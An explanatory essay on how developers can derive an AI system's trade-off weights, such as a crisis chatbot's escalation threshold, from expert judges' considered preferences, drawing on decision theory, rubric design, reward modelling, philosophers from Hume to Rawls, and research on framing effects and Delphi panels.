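# Setting an AI system's trade-offs from expert judges' considered preferences, and when the judges disagree too much

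## What has to be set, and why experts are asked

Many AI systems have to weigh one harm against another. A medical triage system that sends more people to hospital misses fewer emergencies but also sends more people who don't need to go. Better predictions reduce this conflict but rarely remove it, so the system needs a *trade-off weight*, a number for how much of one good or harm is worth one unit of another.

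One way to set the weight is to ask people with relevant experience what they prefer after careful thought, and then train or tune the system to match. Here, each of these people is called a *judge*, a group of them is a *panel*, and the weight, score or ranking that the system has to match is the *target*. Much of the useful theory comes from doctors and decision analysts, who worked on questions of this kind long before language models existed. The method is fairly simple if the judges roughly agree, but if they disagree widely, it is unclear what the target should be or whether there is one.

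### The number behind a threshold

The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty. In the invented example used from here on, a public chatbot must decide in each conversation whether to escalate a possible crisis, such as a user who may be about to harm themselves, to a human responder. It can err by missing a real crisis or by escalating a conversation that didn't need a responder. A judge considers a missed crisis *r* times as bad as a needless escalation.

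Count a needless escalation as one unit of harm, so that a missed crisis is *r* units, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Write *p* for the probability that the conversation is a crisis. If the chatbot escalates, it does harm only when there was no crisis, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × 1. If it holds back, the expected harm is *p* × *r*. Escalating is the better choice when

*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

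With *r* = 4, the chatbot should escalate whenever the chance of a crisis is above one in five.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) credits this result to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work on when to treat a patient, and adds that people who choose thresholds in practice have generally not used it. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They guess that most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, which by the same arithmetic means ratios from 9 down to 1.5.

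So any system with a threshold has a cost ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. A developer who leaves the cut-off at 50% has set *r* = 1, which treats a missed crisis as no worse than a wasted call.

Language models that give advice can also behave as though they had a cost ratio. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability that a patient in a written case needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then found the single cost ratio that best fitted each model's two sets of answers. The ratios varied substantially between models, and between settings of the same model that allowed more or less reasoning.

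Yamin and colleagues started with ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested earlier in 2026. It sent only about 48% of true emergencies to an emergency department, and wrongly sent about 10% of the other cases. The model it reportedly ran on was very good at ranking urgent cases above the rest. When Yamin and colleagues told that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it routed correctly rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the service's failure therefore seems to have happened because nobody had stated how the two errors should be weighed. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because at the same false-alarm rate the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities would have allowed. The version that Ramaswamy's group tested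 was no longer available for checking.

In psychiatric triage, chatbots mostly err in the other direction. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested them on 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-rated 5.5% of the emergencies, and 763 of their 786 wrong answers overstated the urgency. That may be the right trade-off for psychiatry, or the chatbots may overstate urgency far too often. Accuracy figures cannot settle which, because the answer depends on *r*.

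### Points in a rubric

Most of what a chatbot produces is text, and there the weights often sit in a *rubric*: a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth some number of points. A grader, these days often another language model, checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

Each *v* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. Developers use the score to compare models. They can also use it as the reward in training, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed, and the weights then determine what the model learns to do more of.

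The weights can matter more than the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly gives Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. Every criterion in the rubric is reasonable, but weighting them equally gives the wrong answer the higher score.

Some developers have experts assign the points. For *PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote questions based on their work and a rubric for each. For every criterion they first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a nonzero whole number from −10 to +10. An expert who gives one criterion 9 points and another 3 has set a trade-off in which meeting the first counts as much as meeting three like the second. In *MBABench-2.0*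 (2026), a test of how well AI agents build spreadsheets, the finance experts' weights varied more widely. Among the general criteria, the smallest weight was 0.08% of the total, for the right file extension, and the largest was 10.36%, for the accuracy of the final calculation, about 130 times as much. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats such weights as testable claims about relative importance, which seems right.

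The dispute would have consequences for a crisis chatbot. *DistressBench* (2026) tests models on 718 conversations, using criteria written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. How bad that makes the model look depends on how many points recognition and the action each earn. Different combinations of points can also add up to the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, so a perceptive but useless answer can tie with a clumsy one that gives the right phone number.

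### Choices that train a reward model

Developers can also leave the weights unwritten and train or evaluate a system on people's judgments of its outputs. Methods that do this are generally called *learning from human feedback*. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are appealing because a formula for good behaviour is extremely hard to write, while people can often recognise a good answer.

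In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* to the choices. This is a second model that takes an answer and returns a single number, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, give the usual form of the fit:

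probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B))

Here *R* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards mean an even split. A one-point gap means about 73% prefer A, and a two-point gap means about 88% do.

Suppose people repeatedly choose between a warm reply that omits the crisis line and a brisk reply that includes it, and 73% of the choices go to the brisk one. The reward model then scores the brisk reply about one point higher, and training pushes the chatbot to give up warmth to include the crisis line. Nobody wrote down a weight or had to defend one. If the people choosing have quite different views of a good reply, the model combines those views into a single reward. An and Du's main complaint is that this is a collective decision the developers may not notice they are making.

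### Fact and value in one answer

The threshold rule depends on a judgment of fact and a judgment of value. The probability *p* is how likely a crisis is, and the ratio *r* is how bad it is to miss a crisis compared with escalating needlessly. Records of what happened to earlier users can show that a judge's probabilities were wrong. The same records might give her reasons to revise *r*, but they cannot prove that 8 is the correct ratio and 5 is not. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie argued in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992) that policy-makers who fail to separate questions of fact from questions of value waste knowledge and get into unnecessary disputes.

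An expert's decision about whether to escalate a conversation depends on both the estimated chance of a crisis and *r*, but experts don't state these separately unless asked. Two judges may both say yes to escalating the same conversation for different reasons. One thinks there is a 30% chance of a crisis and holds *r* = 3, so her threshold is 25%. The other thinks the chance is only 5% but holds *r* = 40, so his threshold is about 2.4%. A developer who records only their answers will never learn that they disagree about both the chance and *r*. Another two judges may both hold *r* = 5 but give different answers because one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 25%. Better information about crises could resolve that disagreement.

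Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Their model suggests that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists, who are more likely to miss cases, therefore sensibly set a lower threshold for diagnosing it. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions. Someone who looked only at the decisions could easily mistake a less skilled radiologist for a more cautious one.

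Asking for *r* outright helps, but judges' answers still depend on some factual beliefs. A missed crisis is worse if such crises often end in death and if a responder could have helped. A needless escalation is worse if the user stops confiding in anyone afterwards. A judge from an overstretched crisis line might answer *r* = 2 because she believes that each wasted call keeps a desperate caller waiting. If the queue is actually short, her number is too low by her own values.

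### Why developers ask experts

Yamin and colleagues point out that no ratio *r* is correct everywhere, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public insurer might reasonably want different ones. Somebody's preference therefore has to determine *r*. Developers could choose it themselves, but they have usually dealt with neither a missed crisis nor a wasted call-out.

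*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) considers a model that would flag calls for a supervisor to review. It notes that an unnecessary review may take a few minutes of the supervisor's time, while missing a high-risk caller could have far more serious consequences. Hardly anyone would disagree, and this puts *r* above 1, but a developer can't work out from it whether to use 5 or 500.

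Past decisions carry the mixture that Chan and colleagues found, so copying them is less objective than it looks, though sometimes they are all there is. A system trained to imitate the radiologists would inherit caution that made sense for a person with weak diagnostic skill, even though it might read the X-rays better than that person did. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) objects to a related shortcut, in which evaluators use a trained model's own scores in place of the cost ratio. The model was trained to estimate outcomes, not how much they matter. The paper advises asking domain experts for plausible bounds on the ratio.

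Experts are asked because they have seen both kinds of error and what followed, and because hiring a few of them is affordable. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, and a handful of specialists can produce that many. With so few specialists, each one's opinions have a large effect on the model.

### Five judges

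The invented chatbot's developers ask five experienced judges how many times worse a missed crisis is than a needless escalation, and the judges answer 2, 3, 5, 20 and 40. The last column of the table applies each answer to a conversation with a 10% chance of being a crisis.

| Judge's *r* | Escalate when the chance of a crisis exceeds | At a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Hold back |
| 3 | 25% | Hold back |
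| 5 | 16.7% | Hold back |
| 20 | 4.8% | Escalate |
| 40 | 2.4% | Escalate |

A hundred such conversations would contain about ten crises. Escalating all of them wastes the responders' time on about ninety, and escalating none misses the ten crises. The judge with *r* = 5 considers ten missed crises as bad as fifty needless escalations, so this judge would not escalate. The judge with *r* = 20 considers them as bad as two hundred, and so would escalate. Both judges' arithmetic is correct, and they may be using the same probability.

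The developers still have to set one threshold. They could average the five answers or take the middle one, among other rules, and the choice changes how the chatbot behaves. They also have to ask whether the answers justify any single threshold, since five people whose thresholds range from 2.4% to 33.3% may not share a view that one number could represent.

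## Who counts as an experienced judge

The developers who collected five answers between 2 and 40 influenced the result by choosing whom to ask. They could have asked crisis-line workers, psychiatrists or people who have been suicidal themselves, all of whom can fairly claim experience. Philosophers have long tried to say what makes one person's preference count for more than another's. David Hume asked this about critics of poetry, John Stuart Mill about people comparing two pleasures, and John Rawls about people settling conflicts of interest.

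### What a judge needs

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume concluded that some people's feelings about art are better guides than others'. A feeling about a poem can't be false, yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. Hume's true judge has good sense, so he can see what a work is for and whether its parts serve that purpose. He has delicacy, meaning he notices small ingredients in a mixture. He has practised judging the art in question and compared works of very different quality. He is also free of prejudice, which for Hume includes taking up the position of the audience the artist had in mind. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

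Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Their verdict deserves respect because they detected something real. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but this would have been harder to prove. Developers who ask judges for *r* always face that difficulty, because no record of past crises can prove a ratio right.

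Mill's judge needs fewer qualities. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill says that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. They must still be capable of enjoying both, and it helps if they habitually observe themselves. Mill gives no weight to the fool's opinion that his life is better than Socrates', because the fool knows only one of the two lives and so can't compare them.

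Mill applies the same test to pains, and to whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain, which is very nearly the developers' question. He allows that judges may prefer one pleasure to another so strongly that no amount of the second would make up for losing the first, which would make the trade-off weight infinite.

Rawls was looking for a reasonable way to decide which of several competing interests should come first. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he lists four things that a competent judge must have:

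- normal intelligence, which he is careful not to set too high;
- the knowledge of the world that one would expect of an average intelligent person, together with the facts of the case in hand;
- reasonableness, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and knowing one's own biases well enough to allow for them;
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, either from having lived with them or from imagining carefully what they mean to the people who have them.

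Rawls chose these traits because they help people find things out in any inquiry. He rejects qualifications based on race, class or membership of an institution, since none has a known connection with finding things out. By this standard, a psychiatrist's licence matters only as a sign of what she knows. Rawls's competent judge need not be an expert. A thoughtful bus driver with a good briefing on how crises unfold could qualify, provided he could imagine the positions of both the caller and the responder whom the chatbot interrupts.

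### When qualified judges differ

Mill, Hume and Rawls would each treat the five judges differently. Mill says that when qualified judges differ, the majority's judgment is final, because there is no higher authority to appeal to. For the conversation with a 10% chance of being a crisis, three of the five judges would hold back, so under this rule the chatbot would too. The rule nearly always produces an answer, but Mill's original test required the agreement of "all or almost all", and a three-to-two vote is much weaker evidence.

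Hume would first look for a fault in one of the judges and, if he found one, discount that judge's answer. The judge who answered 2 may never have dealt with a missed crisis, and the one who answered 40 may be reacting to a death last month. But sometimes judges disagree only because of temperament or the customs of their time and place. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Hume calls such differences blameless and thinks it pointless to look for a standard that would settle them.

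Hume is much less tolerant of moral differences. When an ancient poet describes cruelty without condemning it, he counts this as a real flaw in the poem and refuses to adjust his feelings to suit it. A choice between missed suicides and wasted calls seems more like a moral question than a taste for Ovid, so Hume's allowance for blameless differences may not cover the spread from 2 to 40.

Rawls is the strictest. He sets conditions on how each judgment is made, for instance that the judge has nothing to gain from it, and he also considers how far the judges agree. If a third of the competent judges decide a type of case one way, a third decide it the opposite way, and the rest say they don't know, he counts none of their answers as considered judgments, because it would be unreasonable to trust any of them. By this standard, the five judges' answers would not give the developers a target,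 however well qualified each judge was. Rawls hoped that people might find principles that would settle such cases and that nearly all competent judges would accept after open discussion, but he expected this to work only in limited areas, one at a time.

### The argument from experience

Developers who hire experienced judges are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. A person who has experienced both options knows what each is like.
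2. Knowing what each is like improves a preference between them.
3. So an experienced person's preference is evidence of which option is better.

Mill draws a stronger conclusion, that the judges' preference is decisive. The developers need only the weaker version, which is easier to defend but still has problems.

People who work in a field have often experienced less than their job titles suggest. A crisis-line worker has heard many callers in danger, but unless she has been one herself, she knows a missed crisis only as the person answering the call. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a more general version of this worry against the idea that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew at first hand every life open to her. No one could know all of those lives, because some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has lived in ten countries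 can no longer find out what it is like to be content in a village she has never left.

The best reply is that the developers need people who understand two fairly specific harms better than most, not people who can compare whole lives, and such people exist. A panel can also know more than any of its members, since one judge may know missed crises well and another needless escalations. That helps, but Hume and Mill both considered it essential for a judge to have compared the things being judged, and each of these judges knows only one of the two harms.

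L. A. Paul, also a philosopher, raised a different difficulty, that experience can change what a person cares about. In her best-known example, someone has to decide whether to become a vampire without being able to know what it is like. If they are delighted afterwards, they will be judging by a vampire's preferences. Something similar could happen to a counsellor who used to say *r* = 5 and says 40 after one of her callers dies. She may have learned how terrible a missed crisis is, but she may also be so shaken that she can no longer give the other harm enough weight.

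Mill ran into this problem and dealt with it too quickly. He knew that many people who love poetry and ideas when young become lazy and selfish later. They seem to have tried both kinds of life and chosen the lower one. Mill answers that they didn't choose it, because by then they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures. That may be true of some of them, but he is counting a change towards the higher pleasures as learning and a change away from them as damage. He doesn't explain how to tell the two apart without first deciding which pleasures are better.

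The developers can partly resolve this by asking the counsellor what she learned. If she says that callers who sound calm are in danger more often than she had thought, the developers can check this and tell the other judges. If their answers also move towards 40, her change of mind looks like learning. If she can say only that it feels different now, nobody can be sure whether she learned something, and her answer should count as weaker evidence than her years of service might suggest.

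### Facts, values and the choice of judges

Someone could also accept all these claims about experience and still doubt that it gives experts any authority over values. A toxicologist knows what dose of a chemical harms a river, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how many jobs a clean river is worth. On this view, the developers should ask the experts for facts and get *r* from somebody else, perhaps the people who will use the chatbot.

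Expertise would enter only through the briefing. This is close to Rawls's view that normally intelligent people can judge once they know the facts.

The best reply is that a briefing can't convey everything. People who have never talked with a frightened caller may badly misjudge what it is like to have a stranger turn up at the door, which would distort how they weigh that harm. This is a reason to listen to experts about what the harms are like, but not to give them the final say on how the harms compare.

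Developers can go wrong by choosing judges based on their verdicts. For example, they might drop the judge who answered 40 because a sensible person wouldn't say that, and then report that sensible people agree on a low ratio. To avoid this problem, Rawls defined competence without mentioning a judge's decisions or principles. Otherwise, agreement among competent judges could not be a reason to accept a principle. Even so, Alican (2017) complains in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that the outcome was more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed.

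Hume had a similar answer. He says that whether a person has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do other facts. But it is hard to tell whether somebody is prejudiced without looking at her verdicts, so some circularity may return. The developers can reduce it by testing judges on questions with known answers. Before anyone mentions *r*, they could show each judge old conversations whose outcomes are known, ask for the probability of a crisis, and keep the judges who estimate well. This would be like emptying the barrel, although it tests only their grasp of the facts.

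### How steady trained judges are

Hume thought that practice makes a judge's verdicts clearer and surer. Professional philosophers have had plenty of practice with moral puzzles, so they make a good test of this claim. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read such puzzles affected their answers about as much as other people's.

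The same two researchers then tried to find conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In one, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, he pushes a man into its path, or drops someone into it by pulling a lever.

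Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 among those who read about it first and 4.2 among those who had just judged pushing. Of those who read about diverting first, 24% rated the two acts the same, compared with 45% of those who read about pushing first. The order affected the philosophers' ratings about as much as everyone else's.

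Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

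Telling participants to think harder did not reduce the effects of order and wording. Half of them were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent roughly twice as long on the boxcar cases but were no less affected. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions, or who said they already had stable opinions, were no less affected either, although these groups were too small to rule out a modest advantage.

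Perhaps some participants reasonably took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case people read, but the effect was weaker there.

Later work leaves a little more room for expertise. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the wording had no detectable effect on the philosophers' answers. But that result would not be significant after correcting for the five effects tested, and the two groups did not differ significantly across all five cases. In *Priming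 Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), Knobe judges that research on framing effects themselves still looks solid.

The experiments don't test Mill's idea that people should have lived through what they compare, since none of these philosophers has ever diverted a boxcar. But they are evidence against assuming that training and seniority make a judge consistent. The problem isn't limited to philosophers, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students. A crisis counsellor might well answer 20 after reading about deaths and 5 after reading about wasted calls, and developers who asked her only once wouldn't know that her answer depended on the framing.

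### Clinicians and patients

Suppose the developers have to choose between psychiatrists who treat severe depression and people who have lived with it. A psychiatrist may have seen hundreds of patients, some of whom died, and can compare cases. But she saw them mostly in appointments and emergencies. A patient who felt humiliated when responders arrived may never have come back to tell her.

The patient has lived with the illness, and may also have experienced an escalation he didn't need. But he has probably been through only a few episodes, and seen how only one local service handles them. Hume's emphasis on practice and comparison favours the psychiatrist, while Mill would prefer the patient. Rawls could accept either, as long as the psychiatrist tries to imagine what the patient's interests mean to him, and the patient does the same for people whose illness took a different course.

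Nobody on either side has experienced the worst outcome, which is death after a missed crisis. The patients who join a panel have survived any crises that others missed, which might lead them to set *r* too low. Psychiatrists who have lost patients know more about those deaths, but they may also remember being blamed for them, which could lead them to set *r* higher.

Patients' values may also change as they recover. Someone in a crisis may want everyone to leave him alone, and a year later be grateful that they didn't. Another person may resent the intervention for the rest of her life. Treating the grateful patient's later view as the true one and the resentful patient's as a symptom repeats Mill's mistake, unless there is some independent reason to do so.

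The developers could reasonably ask patients what a needless escalation does to a person and psychiatrists how often a missed crisis ends in death, but somebody still has to weigh one harm against the other. If the psychiatrists mostly say 20 and the patients mostly say 5, a majority vote on a panel of four psychiatrists and one patient will probably follow the psychiatrists, and reversing the panel's makeup will probably reverse the result.

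## What makes a preference considered

An experienced judge can still give a careless answer. She may be tired, or worried that her employer will read it, or she may never have thought about the question before. Rawls therefore set separate conditions for judges and for their judgments. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, a judgment counts as *considered* only if it meets seven of them:

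- Nothing bad will happen to the judge for deciding one way rather than the other.
- The judge doesn't stand to gain from the decision.
- The conflict of interests is real, and preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult kind.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- The judgment is stable, both over time and among competent judges.
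- The judge reached it without consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls added the last condition to avoid circularity, as he did when he defined competent judges without mentioning their principles.

The developers can't use this list as it stands. Rawls rules out hypothetical questions, and asking a judge for *r* is one, though judges could at least work from real past conversations. A judge who would put *r* somewhere between 10 and 20 shouldn't have to feel certain of one number. A judge also can't make the others agree with her by thinking more carefully. It is more useful to call one judge's preference considered if it passes the checks below, and to treat agreement between judges separately.

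| Condition | How the developers could check it |
|---|---|
| Adequate information | Ask her how often missed crises end in death and what responders do, and correct any mistakes before she answers |
| Time to reflect | Let her revise her answer the next day |
| No stake or pressure | Hide her answer from her employer and the other judges, and pay her the same whatever she says |
| Stability | Ask again some weeks later, in different words |
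| Endorsement of what follows | Show her which conversations her number would escalate |

A preference could pass all five checks and still be wrong, since people can hold a prejudice steadily and endorse everything that follows from it. But if it fails any of them, the developers shouldn't use it to set the system's trade-offs yet.

Experts may fail the stability check quite often. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight, so this is weak evidence. A changed score also isn't always a fault, because a judge who has learned something in the meantime should change her answer.

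### Snap choices, rules and predictions

A judge who glances at a conversation and clicks "escalate" has made a snap choice, which she may or may not stand by after reading the whole conversation. "Always put safety first" is a rule. Taken literally, it makes *r* infinite, so the chatbot would escalate every conversation with any chance of a crisis, which few people who recite the rule want. A judge may also answer 10 because she thinks most of her colleagues would, which is a prediction of their answers rather than her own preference. Developers can make this less likely by asking separately what she prefers and what she expects the others to say.

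Rules appeal to developers because a language model can read them. Lin and colleagues tested whether explanations from experts help a model imitate their scoring. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. They later answered a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on some examples. The researchers then used *model editing*, which makes small, targeted changes inside a model, to get a small language model to score as each expert did.

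With background information alone, the edited model gave exactly the expert's score between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria changed this rate by between -13.34 and +2.03 percentage points, and adding both the criteria and the expert's reasoning changed it by between -12.86 and +1.63 points. Each version lowered the rate for seven of the nine experts.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also warn that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. The study tried only one model and one editing method, so another possibility is that a small model makes poor use of extra text. In any case, developers should compare a judge's stated rule with her decisions before they train a model on that rule.

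### Testing a weight against cases

When a judge's rule conflicts with her decisions, she could change either. Rawls noticed that people blame others for character traits that they couldn't have changed. When somebody points out that this conflicts with a principle they accept, they often withdraw the blame. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to find out what had gone wrong with the first judgment, such as a false belief about the facts. He later called the state that this back-and-forth aims at *reflective equilibrium*. For a trade-off weight, the procedure is:

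1. The judge states a weight.
2. The developers work out what it implies for particular cases.
3. The judge says which of these verdicts she objects to.
4. She revises the weight or her view of the cases, and they repeat the process until she no longer wants to change either.

Suppose she says *r* = 20, which puts the threshold at 4.8%. The developers show her a made-up day of conversations, leaving out those with a very low chance of a crisis.

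| Chance of a crisis | Conversations | Crises | Needless escalations if the chatbot escalates them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |

With her weight, the chatbot would escalate all 850 conversations, 780 of them needlessly. She says this is far too many, and the developers ask which ones she would drop. She would drop the 5% group and keep the 10% group.

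She drops the 5% group, which has 19 needless escalations for every crisis, so she is treating a missed crisis as less than 19 times as bad as a needless escalation. She keeps the 10% group, which has nine for every crisis, so she is also treating it as more than nine times as bad. Her verdicts fit any *r* between 9 and 19, and she settles on 12.

The developers then show her that, with the change, the chatbot would make 250 escalations instead of 850 but would miss 30 crises a day that it would have caught before. She hadn't pictured those 30 people, so she has to ask herself why she objected. If 780 just looked like a big number, she should probably go back to 20. If she had forgotten how frightening it is when a stranger comes to the door, she has a reason to stay at 12. Or she may have worried that 850 calls would swamp the responders and leave people in danger waiting. In that case each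 needless escalation does more harm the more of them there are, which a single *r* can't represent, and the remedy may be more staff.

She may also find that she would still escalate the 5% group if the user were a child. She can either give up that verdict or use *r* = 20 for children and 12 for adults.

The judge should decide about the cases before she sees what her weight implies for them. Otherwise, she may just repeat the arithmetic. The developers could also start her at *r* = 5 on another day. If she ends up at 7 when she starts at 5 but at 12 when she starts at 20, her answer depends partly on the starting value.

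Peter Singer and other critics objected that reflective equilibrium makes a person's judgments consistent without giving any reason to trust the ones she began with. That seems right, so two careful judges may finish with different weights, though each will know what she is asking the chatbot to do.

### Reflecting as a group

Other judges may know things that she doesn't. One way to let judges influence each other is the *Delphi* procedure, which Dalkey and Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Judges answer privately, an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, and they answer again. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe taking the average of the final-round answers as the group's judgment. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, the summary may contain the median, the spread, the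 judge's own previous answer and written comments. *The COMET Handbook* describes how medical researchers use Delphi to decide which outcomes matter most, a question of value like *r*.

Suppose the five judges see that their median was 5, and change their answers from 2, 3, 5, 20 and 40 to 4, 5, 5, 10 and 15. They may have learned something, or they may have disliked being far from the middle. Many Delphi studies use a cut-off for consensus, but answers can meet it for either reason.

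Feedback has had mixed results on questions with known answers, where researchers can check whether it helps. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback made estimates more accurate. It contrasts this with a study by Lorenz and others (2011), in which people who saw statistics about each other's estimates did no better than people who worked independently. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi in which people influenced each other substantially, even though they were anonymous and even when the questions were purely logical.

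Since *r* has no known answer, researchers need another way to tell better judgment from conformity. One way is to show people how others answered but not why. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 2,159 people. Participants judged everyday dilemmas from an online forum, such as whether it is wrong to hide from a partner that you are a millionaire, and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of forum users agreed with them, and everyone answered again.

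In the control group, which saw nothing about other people's views, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Among people who saw how the forum had split, 15.9% of judgments weakened. Judgments also strengthened more often after people saw the split. Among those who had room to become more confident, 25.9% did, compared with 8.6% in the control group. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar effect from a chatbot's advice about sacrificing one person to save five.

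The participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment weren't experts, and it can be sensible to doubt yourself when most others disagree. But they heard no new arguments, so a panel could converge in the same way without anyone understanding the question better. The experiment doesn't show how much difference the forum's arguments would have made, because none of the groups saw them.

*Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) recommends asking panellists for detailed reasoning and using that as the feedback. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* points out that researchers often don't analyse written comments systematically. Developers with a larger panel could show half the judges only each other's numbers, and the other half only the reasons. If the judges who saw only numbers converged as much as those who saw only reasons, conformity would be a likely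 explanation. The developers could also ask each judge who changed her answer why she did, and ask her for *r* again in private a month later.

In an open discussion, judges can question each other and might discover that one of them pictured a needless escalation as a phone call and another as police at the door. The median of their answers would not show this difference. But *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that meetings are particularly vulnerable to conformity, and a junior counsellor may not want to contradict a senior psychiatrist. A sensible compromise is for judges to discuss openly and then answer privately.

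### Voting on which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to combine individual and group reflection without choosing experts in advance. They tested their method, *moral graph elicitation*, on 500 Americans, who took a median of 15 minutes.

Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot running on the language model GPT-4 asked what the participant thought was important in answering the request, and about choices in their own life. From the participant's answers, it wrote a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that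 the new value clarified what mattered about the old one, or balanced it with other concerns.

If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more.

Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. They were about as likely to approve of values from other scenarios (38.3%) as from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations, but participants may just have approved of anything that sounded wise.

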